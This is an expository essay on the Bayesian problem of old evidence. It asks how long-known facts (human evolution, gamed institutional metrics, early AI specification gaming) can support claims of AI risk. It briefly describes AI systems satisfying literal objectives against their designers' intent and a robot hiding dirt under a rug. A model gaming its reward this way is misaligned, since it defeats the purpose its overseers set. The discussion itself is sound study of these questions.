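# Old evidence in the case for AI risk: evolution, gamed metrics and early specification gaming

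## The AI risk claims and the problem of old evidence

Arguments for AI risk hold that advanced artificial intelligence may come to pursue goals its makers never wanted, and that people may suffer badly as a result. Much of the best-known evidence in these arguments is old. Biologists, economists and programmers knew the facts before anyone used them to argue about advanced AI, and some are familiar to any adult. Philosophers of science use the term *old evidence* for a fact that people already knew when someone proposed or assessed the hypothesis it supposedly supports. Such facts pose a problem for Bayesian confirmation theory, which says that evidence supports a hypothesis by raising its probability. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes this theory as the predominant approach to confirmation in late twentieth-century philosophy of science.

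Three bodies of fact recur in arguments about AI risk. First, natural selection favoured organisms for their inclusive fitness, which is their effect on the number of copies of their genes in later generations, through their own offspring and those of relatives. Yet it produced humans who mostly don't think about that number and who use contraception. Second, when an institution such as a school or police force rewards people for raising a measure, the measure often becomes less reliable, which is called the Goodhart effect. Third, some early AI programs reportedly satisfied their literal objective without achieving what the designer intended, which researchers call specification gaming.

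### What the facts might support

"AI risk" covers claims of very different strength. The *possibility claim* is that a trained AI system (one whose behaviour comes from being automatically adjusted to score better) can go wrong in one of the two ways set out below. The *tendency claim* is that capable systems built with foreseeable methods will usually go seriously wrong in one of these ways. The *catastrophe claim* is that such failures, in sufficiently capable systems, would lead to disaster for humanity.

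One clear case is enough to establish the possibility claim, but even a thousand cases might do little for the tendency claim if someone had picked them out of a million systems that mostly behaved well. The catastrophe claim also depends on things like how much power the systems hold and whether people notice the fault in time to correct it, and birth rates and exam results have little bearing on these. Saying that a fact "supports AI risk" is therefore not enough without saying which claim it supports.

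*Proxy failure* also differs from *goal divergence*. In proxy failure, the measure being optimised doesn't match the purpose it was meant to serve. In goal divergence, an agent produced by selection or training acquires aims that differ from the criterion it was selected or trained on. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded whenever its camera registers no dirt, and it learns to push the dirt under a rug. This is proxy failure, because the robot does what the reward favours but the reward is a poor stand-in for a clean room. Now suppose the reward is faultless, but the dirt in every training room happened to lie near a doorway. The robot may learn to head for doorways, and keep doing so in a house where the dirt is elsewhere. This is goal divergence, because the robot learned the wrong aim even though the reward was sound.

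A fact can be relevant to only one of these failures. Human evolution is relevant to goal divergence but not to proxy failure, because nobody chose inclusive fitness as a stand-in for some further purpose. Exam tables are relevant mainly to proxy failure. Teachers already had aims of their own when a ministry began to reward pass rates, so their response to the reward reveals little about how aims form. Specification gaming is proxy failure by definition, since the literal objective differs from what was intended. A reader could find the record of gamed metrics overwhelming and still have no view about whether training instils the aims it rewards.

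### Credence, Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

A *credence* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly a person expects something to be true. One traditional interpretation, which Strevens traces to Frank Ramsey, links the number to betting, so that a person whose credence in rain is 0.5 will take any bet on rain up to even money.

Bayesians require credences to obey the rules of probability. For instance, if exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them must add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The tickets cost her $105 in total, but exactly one will pay out, so she loses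 $5 whether or not the proposition is true.

A *conditional probability*, written P(E|H), is the probability of E on the supposition that H is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of H. Bayes' theorem follows from this definition in a line or two:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. P(H) is the *prior*, the credence in H before the person learns E. P(H|E) is the *posterior*, and the Bayesian rule of learning, conditionalization, makes it her new credence in H once she has learned E and nothing else. The bottom term, P(E), is how strongly she expected E in the first place, and it is an average over the two cases:

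P(E) = P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not-H) × P(E|not-H)

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher has a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis about AI. She is about to learn whether E is true, and she gives E a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. Out of 100 equally likely possible worlds, the hypothesis is true in 20, and E is true in 18 of those. The hypothesis is false in the other 80, and E is true in 24 of those. When she learns E, she rules out every world without it. The hypothesis is true in 18 of the remaining 42 worlds, so her credence more than doubles, to about 0.43.

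The *likelihood ratio* gives the same result faster. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, which here is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is again a credence of about 0.43. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. A good fit between hypothesis and fact is therefore never enough for support, because the fact may be just as likely if the hypothesis is false.

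### Glymour's argument

All of this assumed that E was new to the researcher. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, Glymour (1980) asked what happens when she already knows it.

If she already knows E for certain, then P(E) = 1. P(E) is an average of P(E|H) and P(E|not-H), weighted by her credences in H and not-H. Neither probability can be greater than 1, so the average can be 1 only if both are 1. They are therefore no longer 0.9 and 0.3, and the likelihood ratio is 1/1. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior of 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.2, which is the same as the prior. In the picture of the 100 worlds, E now holds in every world, so she has none to strike out.

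For any hypothesis H with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, and any fact E known for certain, P(H|E) = P(H), whatever H and E are about. H doesn't have to entail E, so the result also applies to AI risk claims, none of which logically entails anything about contraception or exam results. Glymour thought the conclusion plainly false as a description of science, and called it "the absurdity that old evidence cannot confirm new theory".

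The problem largely remains even if nobody is ever completely certain of anything and P(E) is therefore slightly below 1. If P(E) is 0.99 and H makes E certain, which is the case most favourable to H, the posterior is 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202. The gain is then 0.002, down from 0.23. The researcher also cannot keep her likelihood ratio of 3, because with a prior of 0.2 that ratio is impossible once P(E) rises above about 0.47.

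In *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, Pregel (2023) derives a general limit of this kind for a closely related measure of support. If P(E) is 1 − ε for some small ε, the gain is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.01 when P(E) is 0.99. He objects that a tiny positive number is not enough, because scientists regard some old evidence as strong support, and a theory on which it barely counts as support still gets those cases wrong.

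The shrinkage depends on how one measures support. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, discusses David Christensen's proposal to compare P(H|E) with P(H|not-E) instead of with the prior. In the example above, not-E would refute the hypothesis, so the comparison is between 0.202 and 0, and the support again looks substantial. But when P(E) = 1, calculating P(H|not-E) requires dividing by zero. Strevens, who calls measures of this type palliatives, makes the more basic objection that they don't help a person adjust her credence in a new theory.

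Glymour anticipated other objections. One is that a theory may not entail the exact figure that an astronomer measured. But it can entail that the figure lies in a certain interval, which people already believe. Another is that an ideal reasoner would have thought of every theory in advance and so would never meet a new one. Glymour agreed, but replied that Bayesians set out to explain how good scientists argue, and good scientists do meet new theories and argue for them from old facts.

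Some deny that there is a problem. Jefferys says in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. It is odd that P(E|H) should be 1 for every known fact E. If a coin is fair, the probability of two heads in three tosses is 3/8, and it seems not to matter whether the tosses happen tomorrow or happened yesterday. Strevens answers that a person's credence draws on everything she knows. Once she has seen the tosses, her credence that they came out that way is 1, whatever she supposes about the coin's bias.

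One can still decide to use 3/8. Glymour accepts that for coins, where the credence from just before the toss is available. He doubts whether anything equally definite exists for a scientific theory, and this doubt applies with some force to AI, because no model of AI development assigns a number like 3/8 to the fact that people use contraception.

### Mercury

The standard example is the slow shift of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun. Newtonian mechanics left part of this shift unexplained. Urbain Le Verrier identified the discrepancy in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890 using better values for the planetary masses. As Glymour recounts, both men had approximated an infinite series by its first terms without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. Eric Doolittle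 removed that worry in 1912 by reaching almost the same value as Newcomb with a wholly different method.

Einstein was meanwhile looking for a new theory of gravity. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso worked out what an early version implied for Mercury. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) describes their manuscript, which gives a shift of 1,821 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). This was a hundred times too large because of a mistake in the mass of the Sun. The corrected figure was 18, less than half of what the theory had to explain, and Einstein kept quiet about it. On 18 November 1915, he presented a calculation using different field equations that gave the correct shift of 43 seconds of arc per century.

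Physicists took this as powerful support for general relativity. Glymour conjectures that without it the British would not have mounted the eclipse expedition of 1919, which measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's equations gave a deflection of about 1.7 seconds of arc before anyone had measured one, so the measurement was new evidence, and Bayes' theorem easily explains how it could support the theory. Mercury's anomaly is harder to explain this way. By 1915 astronomers had known of it for half a century and their credence in it was close to 1, so by Glymour's argument it should have barely supported Einstein's theory. Yet Sprenger judges that it confirmed the theory much more than some novel evidence did.

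Mercury is one of several examples of old evidence. Glymour adds Copernicus, who argued from observations made over millennia, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established. Strevens mentions Darwin, who knew about his finches before he became an evolutionist.

### The static and the dynamic problem

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber noticed that Glymour's argument conflates two problems. Garber called them the ahistorical and the historical problem. Sprenger calls them static and dynamic, which is easier to remember.

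The *static problem* is to explain how a known fact can count as support at all. A physicist today already accepts general relativity, and thinking about Mercury's orbit again will not make her more confident in it. She will still cite the orbit as a good reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, and she seems to be right. The difficulty is to say what makes it a good reason if P(H|E) = P(H).

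The *dynamic problem* is to explain how confidence in a hypothesis can rise when someone notices that it explains a known fact. Einstein became more confident in his equations in November 1915 because he learned that they yielded an anomaly he had known about for years. The failure of 1913 shows that he could not have taken this result for granted. The standard theory cannot account for this increase in confidence, because it assumes that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of her hypotheses, so discovering one cannot count as new evidence. Philosophers usually approach the static problem by asking what a person's credences would have been without the fact, and the dynamic problem by treating the discovered connection as the new evidence.

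Eells points out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that the static problem also arises for facts discovered after the theory. The eclipse result was new in 1919, and although it cannot raise an informed person's credence again now, it is still evidence.

In debates about AI, the static problem arises whenever a writer lists an old fact as a reason for a conclusion. Someone who cites human evolution as a reason to expect goal divergence, or school league tables as a reason to expect proxy failure, is usually claiming that the fact favours her conclusion over its rivals, not that it recently changed her credence. Assessing that claim requires a likelihood ratio for the fact. Informed people already know the fact, so their current credences give a ratio of 1, which is useless for this purpose.

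The dynamic problem arises when someone is persuaded by an argument from facts they already knew. A reader who has known about natural selection and contraception since school might become more worried about AI after reading a comparison between selection shaping humans and training shaping a machine. His beliefs about contraception haven't changed, so if the added worry is reasonable, something else must justify it. The same is true of an economist who has taught the Goodhart effect for years and only now sees that a training objective is also a measure under optimization pressure.

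Specification gaming can fall under either problem or neither, because a fact is old only relative to a person. Someone who first hears of a misbehaving program during an argument about AI can conditionalize on it in the ordinary way, because it is new to them. A researcher who has known such stories for a decade cannot conditionalize on them again, so she faces the static problem when she cites them as support, or the dynamic one if she has only just seen that they bear on the tendency claim. A writer who uses evolution only to explain what "goal divergence" means, without claiming that it makes divergence likelier, faces neither problem.

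Glymour's result is right when old facts are merely repeated. A person who has already taken the three bodies of fact into account, including their connections to the AI claims, should not become more confident each time another essay repeats them. Any solution to the problem of old evidence has to explain how these facts support the AI claims without letting them add support each time they are repeated.

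Comparing the AI arguments to the case of Mercury makes them look stronger than they are in one respect. General relativity yields a figure for Mercury's orbit, and such a calculation can come out wrong, as Einstein's did in 1913. The tendency claim yields no figure for anything that happened in human evolution or in a school. Anyone who says that it "explains" such facts has to state the explanation and how much less likely the facts would have been if the claim were false.

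## Measuring support as if the fact were unknown

Colin Howson, a philosopher of science, proposed a solution to the static problem in a series of papers that began in 1984. As Sprenger recounts, Howson measured the support that E gives H by how much a person would change her odds on H if she were only now to learn that E is true. This *counterfactual solution* replaces her actual credences with the ones she would have had if she had not known E.

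On this view, support is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, E supports H for a person if learning E would raise her confidence in H, even though she already knows E and can't learn it again.

### The calculation

Let K be everything the person knows, including E. She removes E from K and works out what her credences would be if the remainder were all she knew. She needs a credence in H and the probabilities of E if H is true and if H is false. E is no longer certain, so the two probabilities can differ, and Glymour's argument that both must equal 1 doesn't apply. She then uses these numbers to calculate the likelihood ratio or the posterior.

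This is easy to do with coins. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, an article on how readily life begins on planets like Earth, considers a coin that has landed heads three times and is either fair or two-headed. If the background knowledge K leaves out the tosses, the result has probability 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin, so it is eight times as probable if the coin is two-headed. Someone who began with even odds should end with a credence of 1/9 that the coin is fair.

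The solution also explains why repeating a fact adds nothing. The tosses give a support ratio of 8 however often people mention them. But the credence of 1/9 already includes that support, so a person who hears about the tosses again has no reason to change that credence.

Howson's proposal addresses only the static problem. Einstein knew about Mercury's anomaly all along, and Pregel objects that pretending he didn't can't explain Einstein's growing confidence. Pregel is criticizing Sprenger, who combines counterfactual credences with the discovery that a theory accounts for the fact.

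### Removing one belief from many

Charles Chihara raised a logical objection to the proposal in 1987. Bayesians usually assume that K contains all of its own logical consequences. If so, deleting E alone achieves nothing, because the remaining beliefs still imply it. A person who knows E also knows "E or G" and "E or not-G" for any unrelated statement G, such as "it is raining in Lima", because both follow from E. Together these two statements imply E whether or not G is true, so at least one of them must also be deleted, and logic doesn't determine which.

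Logicians call this operation *belief contraction*. A common method is to find the largest parts of K that do not imply E and then choose among them, keeping the beliefs the person would be most reluctant to give up. There are usually many such parts, so two people who start with the same K and remove the same fact can end up with different beliefs.

The difficulty is worse in everyday cases. Someone who tries to set aside the fact that people use contraception still knows that pharmacies sell the pill and that a friend takes it. If she keeps these beliefs, she will remain almost certain of E, so the support she measures from E will be close to zero. If she removes everything that points to E, she may lose so much of what she knows about medicine and family life that she can no longer judge how likely E was.

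In *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991), Howson argued that Chihara's objections are easily dissolved. He was less confident in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), where he accepted that some evidence is too entangled with the rest of a person's knowledge to be removed cleanly. A more modest reply is that support is always relative to the knowledge a person keeps, so she should say what that is. This makes little difference for Mercury. An astronomer who sets aside the anomaly can keep Newton's laws and the masses of the planets, and any sensible deletion will leave the anomaly looking very unlikely on Newton's theory.

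### What would have happened without the fact

Other objections rest on a literal reading of "counterfactual". Glymour noted that without E, people might never have thought of H. Eells adds that knowing E may once have saved the person's life, in which case she would have no credences at all without it. This could be true of a woman who knows which mushrooms are poisonous.

Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* repeats a subtler example from Patrick Maher. An author knows her books are popular and takes this as a sign that they are important. If they had not been popular, she would have thought popularity was not a sign of importance. If we take Howson's question literally, then, popularity is not evidence of importance for her. But she does regard it as evidence, and the test was supposed to measure how strong that evidence is by her own standards.

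The reply is that nobody needs to know what would really have happened. The person should still consider H, keep her present standards for judging evidence, and remove only information from what she knows. Whitmire gives an example where this works even though it is absurd to ask what you would have believed without the evidence. Suppose you want to know whether your parents were using contraception when they conceived you, and your evidence is that you exist. He assumes a yearly chance of conception of 0.85 without contraception and 0.01 with it. From even odds, your existence raises the probability that they used none to 0.99. If you had never existed, you would have had no opinion, but the calculation needs only the probability of your conception as someone could have judged it beforehand.

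Howson's calculation doesn't account for whether someone built the hypothesis around the fact. If a person formed H to explain E, H may fit E because she made it fit.

### When there is no number to find

Even if the person knows what to remove, she may have no definite credence once she has removed it. Glymour and Garber both raised this objection. Sprenger thinks it means we can hardly tell whether the support in a given case is strong, weak or nil.

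One could instead use the credences the person actually had just before she learned E. But she may have come to believe E gradually, in which case there was no such moment. The result would also depend on the order in which she learned things. In an example from Eells, her credence in a theory is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 given E alone, 0.9 given another fact F alone, and 0.8 given both. Learning E first raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.7, but learning it after F lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8. The same person with the same final beliefs would therefore have to count E as evidence for the theory or against it, depending on which fact she learned first.

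Eells reports a suggestion by Brian Skyrms that avoids this problem by starting from an initial credence and comparing the result of adding all the evidence with the result of adding all of it except E. In the example, the credence is 0.8 with E and 0.9 without it, so E counts against the theory regardless of the order in which the facts were learned. But the test fails in other cases. If H is the statement "E or F", and E and F are both known, leaving out either one makes no difference because the other already guarantees H. By this test, neither fact supports H, although each proves it.

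Howson eventually gave up the counterfactual solution. Apart from the entanglement of evidence, he decided that it was incoherent for a *subjective* Bayesian, who takes probabilities to be a person's actual degrees of belief. If someone is certain of E, their degree of belief in E is 1, and a calculation that gives E a lower probability no longer describes their beliefs. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses his change of mind in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017). She argues that one can subtract known data in formal statistics, where a model gives a probability to every possible result, but not in historical cases like Mercury.

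Howson's new position kept the calculation but changed the interpretation of the probabilities. He now treated a probability as a relation between a statement and specified information, much as a conclusion follows from its premises regardless of who knows them. For Mercury, that information is the physics of 1915 without the anomaly. Einstein's figure of 43 fell within the astronomers' measured range of 45 ± 5, so Howson sets the anomaly's probability on Einstein's theory at 1. He sets it extremely low on classical mechanics.

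Howson doesn't need an exact prior for Einstein's theory, because the ratio is so large. Suppose, for illustration, that classical mechanics gave the anomaly a probability of 1 in 1,000. A prior of 0.1 then becomes about 0.99, and a prior of 0.01 becomes 0.91. If the ratio were only 3, the same two priors would become 0.25 and 0.03. Howson accepts that smaller ratios leave the conclusion less determinate, and he thinks a theory of evidence should reflect this.

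However, the prior can't be ignored altogether. Howson imagines that someone tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times and gets an unremarkable number of heads. The hypothesis that the coin gave exactly this number *and* that most of the moon is made of green cheese makes the result certain, so the likelihood ratio heavily favours it over the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Nobody should believe it, because its prior was zero or nearly zero.

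The AI claims don't predict exact figures, and they also lack the single rival that made the Mercury case easy to assess. Howson could replace "Einstein's theory is false" with "classical mechanics is true" because physicists took no other rival seriously. The tendency claim has several rivals. For example, training may usually instil the intended aims, or failures may be common but mild. P(E|not-H), the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, is an average over all these rivals, weighted by how likely each one is.

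### Ur-priors

Meacham discusses a way to do without the imagined person who lacks the fact. An *ur-prior* is a probability function that represents how someone should respond to evidence, before she takes any particular evidence into account. Her credence in H at any time should then equal the ur-prior probability of H conditional on all her current evidence. To find out whether E supports H, she compares two of its values:

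up(H | B and E) and up(H | B)

Here B is the background assumed in the question, and E supports H if the value on the left is higher. B need not contain everything else she knows, which solves the puzzle about "E or F". If B leaves out both facts, each of them supports H. If B includes F, E adds no further support, which is also correct.

With an ur-prior, the order of learning also no longer matters. The author can count popularity as evidence of importance, because she applies her actual standards. Someone who has always known E can still ask what it supports, because the ur-prior doesn't have to match any state of mind she was ever in.

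This approach requires an explanation of where the ur-prior comes from. If it can be any function that yields a person's credences when combined with her evidence, there may be too many candidates. Meacham shows that if she has always been certain of E, such functions can give E any starting probability above 0, including 1. They differ on whether E supports anything, and her beliefs don't determine which one to use. Meacham prefers to identify the ur-prior with her *evidential standards*, which might consist of her dispositions to form beliefs or her opinions about what she ought to believe. These can also be vague, and they can change without new evidence. Meacham admits that his account doesn't cover how they should change.

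Timothy Williamson's more demanding theory of evidential probability starts from a single probability function that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, and it takes a person's evidence to be everything she knows. Meacham counts Williamson among those who hold that each body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. If that is right, there is a correct answer to how strongly human evolution supports the tendency claim, but as Meacham points out, we can accept that a correct function exists without knowing what it is. Das argues in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that any attempt to justify the ur-prior rule by the accuracy of the resulting beliefs will be in tension with conceptions of evidence like Williamson's.

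### The paradox of ignorance

An ur-prior can also contain too much information. *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, a forum post, relates an example by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Two agents want to know whether every number has a certain property. The weaker agent can't tell in advance whether a given number has it, so it checks small numbers one by one. Each success is a mild surprise and makes the general statement more probable. The stronger agent can work out the small cases immediately, so it gives them probability 1 from the start. They therefore can't raise its credence in the general statement, and it has to look for evidence among larger numbers, which are harder to check.

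Suppose the statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The weaker agent checks 4, 6, 8 and so on and grows confident. The stronger agent was already certain about the first million cases, so checking them can't raise its confidence. Although its extra knowledge should have helped, it may be no more confident in the general statement than it was at the start.

This is awkward for the counterfactual solution because the stronger agent never learned the small cases, so it has no earlier credences to return to. We could give it a less informed ur-prior, in which the small cases are uncertain, but the amount of support they provide would then depend on how much ignorance we chose to build in.

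People are often in a similar position. An adult who has worked in large organisations has a general sense of what happens when managers reward a number, though she may not remember any case that taught her this. If she sets aside the cases she can name, she still has that general sense, so those cases seem to add little support.

The opposite mistake is to count the same facts twice. Suppose her credence in the tendency claim today is 0.3, partly because of what she knows about gamed metrics. She then reads an essay about gamed metrics, decides that they have a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplies her current odds by 3. Her odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, and her credence rises to 0.56. The ratio may be right, but the prior is wrong because it already includes the evidence. Someone who estimates the ratio as if the fact were unknown must estimate the prior the same way.

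### A procedure for the three bodies of fact

The following steps give a rough estimate of how far an old fact supports an AI claim.

1. **State E precisely.** "Institutions game their metrics" could mean that it has happened, that it happens often, or that researchers have published many examples. These have different probabilities and support different claims.
2. **Name the person who doesn't know E.** For gamed metrics she might be an economist who understands incentives but hasn't seen the results of any real scheme. For specification gaming she might be an engineer who has trained programs but hasn't read the stories. Human evolution is harder, since anyone who tries to imagine not knowing what people want is a person who wants things.
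3. **List what else must go, and what must stay.** Whatever makes E nearly certain has to go, unless the question is what E adds to it. Knowledge of how E came to her attention has to stay. If she read about a misbehaving program in a collection of misbehaving programs, she must not treat it as a program picked at random.
4. **Estimate P(E|H) and P(E|not-H).** H should be one claim, such as the tendency claim for proxy failure alone, and not-H should include every serious rival.
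5. **Report a range.** Repeat the estimate with other reasonable deletions and other reasonable numbers, and give the lowest and highest ratios.

The third step can matter more than the others. Suppose a ministry begins to reward schools for their pass rates. Pass rates rise, but pupils do no better on a separate test that carries no reward. Call this result E, and let H be the tendency claim for proxy failure. A school has no direct connection with a future AI system, so E can support H only through a more general statement. Let G be the statement that strong pressure on a measure usually pulls it away from its purpose, whoever or whatever applies the pressure. In this invented example, E has a probability of 0.9 if G is true and 0.2 if G is false, and once the truth of G is fixed, H makes no further difference to the probability of E.

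With the *narrow* deletion, the person forgets only what happened in the schools. She still knows about police forces and hospitals that gamed their targets, so she is almost sure of G whether or not H is true. With the *broad* deletion, she forgets every case of a gamed measure, and her credence in G depends heavily on H.

| Deletion | P(G\|H) | P(G\|not-H) | P(E\|H) | P(E\|not-H) | Likelihood ratio |
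|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.886 | 0.865 | 1.02 |
| Broad | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 1.85 |

In the first row, P(E|H) is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2. The other entries work the same way. The schools did the same thing in both rows, but the support is almost nothing in one and a ratio of nearly 2 in the other.

Both deletions are valid. The narrow one measures how much the school evidence adds to everything else she knows about gamed measures, and the broad one measures how much it would add for someone who had never come across such a case. A writer who presents the schools as one more example should use the ratio from the narrow deletion. A writer who presents them as the whole case for proxy failure may use the ratio from the broad deletion, but only with a prior that also leaves out the police and hospital examples.

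The table also shows that a sceptic should question the step from schools to AI. She can accept everything about the schools but deny that institutions and machines have much in common here. She will then say that G, which covers both, is about as likely whether or not H is true. If P(G|H) and P(G|not-H) are equal, the ratio is 1 under either deletion, and the schools don't support the claim about AI.

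## Treating the discovered explanation as the new evidence

The *learning-of-entailment solution* to the dynamic problem treats Einstein's discovery that his equations produced Mercury's anomaly as the evidence that raised his confidence. The philosophers Garber, Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto published versions of it in 1983. They hold that learning L, the statement "H entails E", can make a person more confident in H even though P(E) = 1.

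### Garber's device

Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow an agent to learn L. If H entails E, it does so in every possible state of the world, so anyone who bets against L is sure to lose. Avoiding sure losses therefore seems to require a credence of 1 in L from the start, and Glymour's argument then applies to L just as it did to E. Garber thought this requirement absurd. To him, not knowing the smallest prime above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

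The statistician I. J. Good had suggested letting probabilities "evolve", so that when a person learns L, she changes P(E|H) to 1 and adjusts her other credences to fit. But if she knew E before she learned L, P(E|H) was already 1, so she has nothing to change.

Garber instead compared Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator, not to a scientific robot that has to represent every truth. The user enters only the statements she cares about, such as H, E and L, and the calculator treats each as a unit with no inner structure. A possible state of the world is then any way of marking these statements true or false. L is false in some of these states, so she can bet against it without being sure to lose, and her credence in it can be anything between 0 and 1.

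One rule connects L to its meaning:

P(H and E and L) = P(H and L)

Anyone who accepts both H and L must therefore accept E, a rule logicians call *modus ponens*. Garber proved that, apart from a few trivial cases, infinitely many probability functions obey this rule and also do what the solution needs, which is to give E a probability of 1 and make P(H|L) greater than P(H). This holds for any values of P(H) and P(L) strictly between 0 and 1.

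In his example, P(H) and P(L) are both 0.4, and the probability that both are true is 0.3. E is true in all of 100 equally likely worlds, so learning E again would rule out none of them. L is true in only 40. When the person learns L, she rules out the other 60. H is true in 30 of the 40 that remain, so her credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.75.

The rule would also have allowed H and L to overlap in only 10 worlds, and learning L would then have lowered her credence to 0.25. Once P(E) = 1, the rule excludes nothing, because E is true in every world where H and L are both true. Garber showed that discovering an entailment can raise confidence, but did not show when it should.

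### Jeffrey's assumption and Earman's objection

Jeffrey tried to supply the missing conditions. The simplest case is a scientist who is certain that H either entails E or refutes it, but doesn't know which. She knows that E is true, so if H refutes E, H is false. All her credence in H therefore lies in the worlds where H entails E, which gives

P(H|L) = P(H) / P(L)

If P(H) is 0.2 and P(L) is 0.5, learning L doubles her credence in H to 0.4. L could have turned out to be false, which would have counted against H.

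The philosopher John Earman objected that scientists are rarely certain what a theory implies about a phenomenon. They usually find out gradually whether it implies anything definite. Even Einstein's published explanation of Mercury's orbit was incomplete, because he hadn't proved that his solution to the field equations was the only one for the conditions he assumed.

According to Sprenger, Jeffrey himself relied on the weaker assumption that learning that H settles whether E is true doesn't lower the scientist's credence in H. Jeffrey's example was Newton, who was convinced that his theory of gravitation would have consequences for the tides before he knew what they were, and counted this in its favour. Sprenger replies that this was a good reason to work on the theory but no reason to believe it, since a theory that has consequences for more subjects has more ways to be wrong.

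Earman also found an odd restriction on the weaker assumption. If H is as likely to refute E as to entail it, the assumption can hold only if P(H) is at most 0.5. This is because someone who thought H probable has now learned that H has an even chance of contradicting a known fact, which should make her doubt H.

Earman considered assuming instead that H is more probable if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor its negation. Sprenger thinks this comes too close to assuming the conclusion.

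None of these versions suits the AI claims, which neither entail nor refute the old facts.

### Comparing a hypothesis with its best competitor

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replaced entailment with explanation. Let X be the statement that H adequately explains E, and let Y be the statement that H's best competitor adequately explains E. "Explains" here means "would explain if true", so a person can accept X without accepting H. For someone who knows E, they propose four conditions:

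1. P(H | X and not-Y) > P(H | not-X and not-Y)
2. P(H | X and not-Y) > P(H | not-X and Y)
3. P(H | X and Y) > P(H | not-X and Y)
4. P(H | X and Y) ≥ P(H | not-X and not-Y)

Each condition compares a case where H explains E with a case where it doesn't. The first and third require H to be more probable when it explains E, holding fixed whether the competitor does. The second compares the case where only H explains E with the case where only the competitor does. The fourth is the least obvious, since it requires H to be at least as probable when both hypotheses explain E as when neither does.

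It follows that P(H|X) > P(H). P(H|X) is an average of the two probabilities on the left of these inequalities, and P(H|not-X) is an average of the two on the right. Each probability on the left is at least as high as each on the right, and three of the four comparisons are strict. So if all four combinations of X and Y are possible, P(H|X) is higher than P(H|not-X). P(H) lies between the two, so learning X raises it. The proof doesn't require P(E) to be 1 or any other particular value.

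Suppose a person thinks the four combinations equally likely and has these credences in H:

| | Competitor explains E (Y) | Competitor doesn't (not-Y) |
|---|---|---|
| **H explains E (X)** | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **H doesn't (not-X)** | 0.1 | 0.2 |

These numbers satisfy all four conditions. Her credence in H starts at the average of the four cells, which is 0.3. When she learns that H explains E, only the top row remains, and her credence rises to 0.45. If she then learns that the competitor explains E too, only the top left cell remains, and her credence returns to 0.3.

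Both changes are reasonable. Her 0.45 was an average of 0.6 and 0.3, and was right only while she thought the competitor was equally likely to fail or succeed. If the top left number had been 0.25, she would even have finished below where she began, starting at about 0.29 and ending at 0.25. The theorem guarantees a gain from learning X, but she may lose that gain later.

Learning X can also support H when the competitor's success is already known. Someone who knew Y from the start would have begun at 0.2, the average of the left column, and learning X would have raised her credence to 0.3. The two people end with the same credence because they have the same information. A writer who reports only the step from 0.3 to 0.45 leaves out half of the account.

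### Explanations that only make a fact probable

Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, grants for the sake of argument that Garber's solution works when H entails E, but doubts that the four conditions hold when H only makes E probable.

In one of his examples, doctors have known for some time that a patient has lung cancer, and H is the hypothesis that the patient smokes. They now learn X, that smoking explains lung cancer, in the sense that it makes the disease sufficiently probable. If they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, those frequencies determined how confident they should be that the patient smokes. The frequencies screen off X, meaning that they make it irrelevant to H, so P(H|X) = P(H).

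If the doctors learn the frequencies only now, they should change their credence, but then the frequencies are ordinary new evidence and there is no problem of old evidence. Kinney thinks that even in this case, the explanatory claim adds nothing once they have the frequencies. He takes this principle from William Roche and Elliott Sober, and acknowledges that other philosophers dispute it.

The remaining cases involve no frequencies at all. Suppose two materials are stored together for the first and only time, and the warehouse catches fire. Chemists later propose a hypothesis, H, on which these materials probably ignite when they are close together. Hartmann and Fitelson seem to need a case like this, but their first condition holds only if H is more likely to explain the fire when H is true than when it is false. The natural reason to accept this is that a true theory of such events should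 explain them, but there have been no other such events. If the chemists appeal to the behaviour of similar materials, they are using frequencies again, and the support will come from those frequencies.

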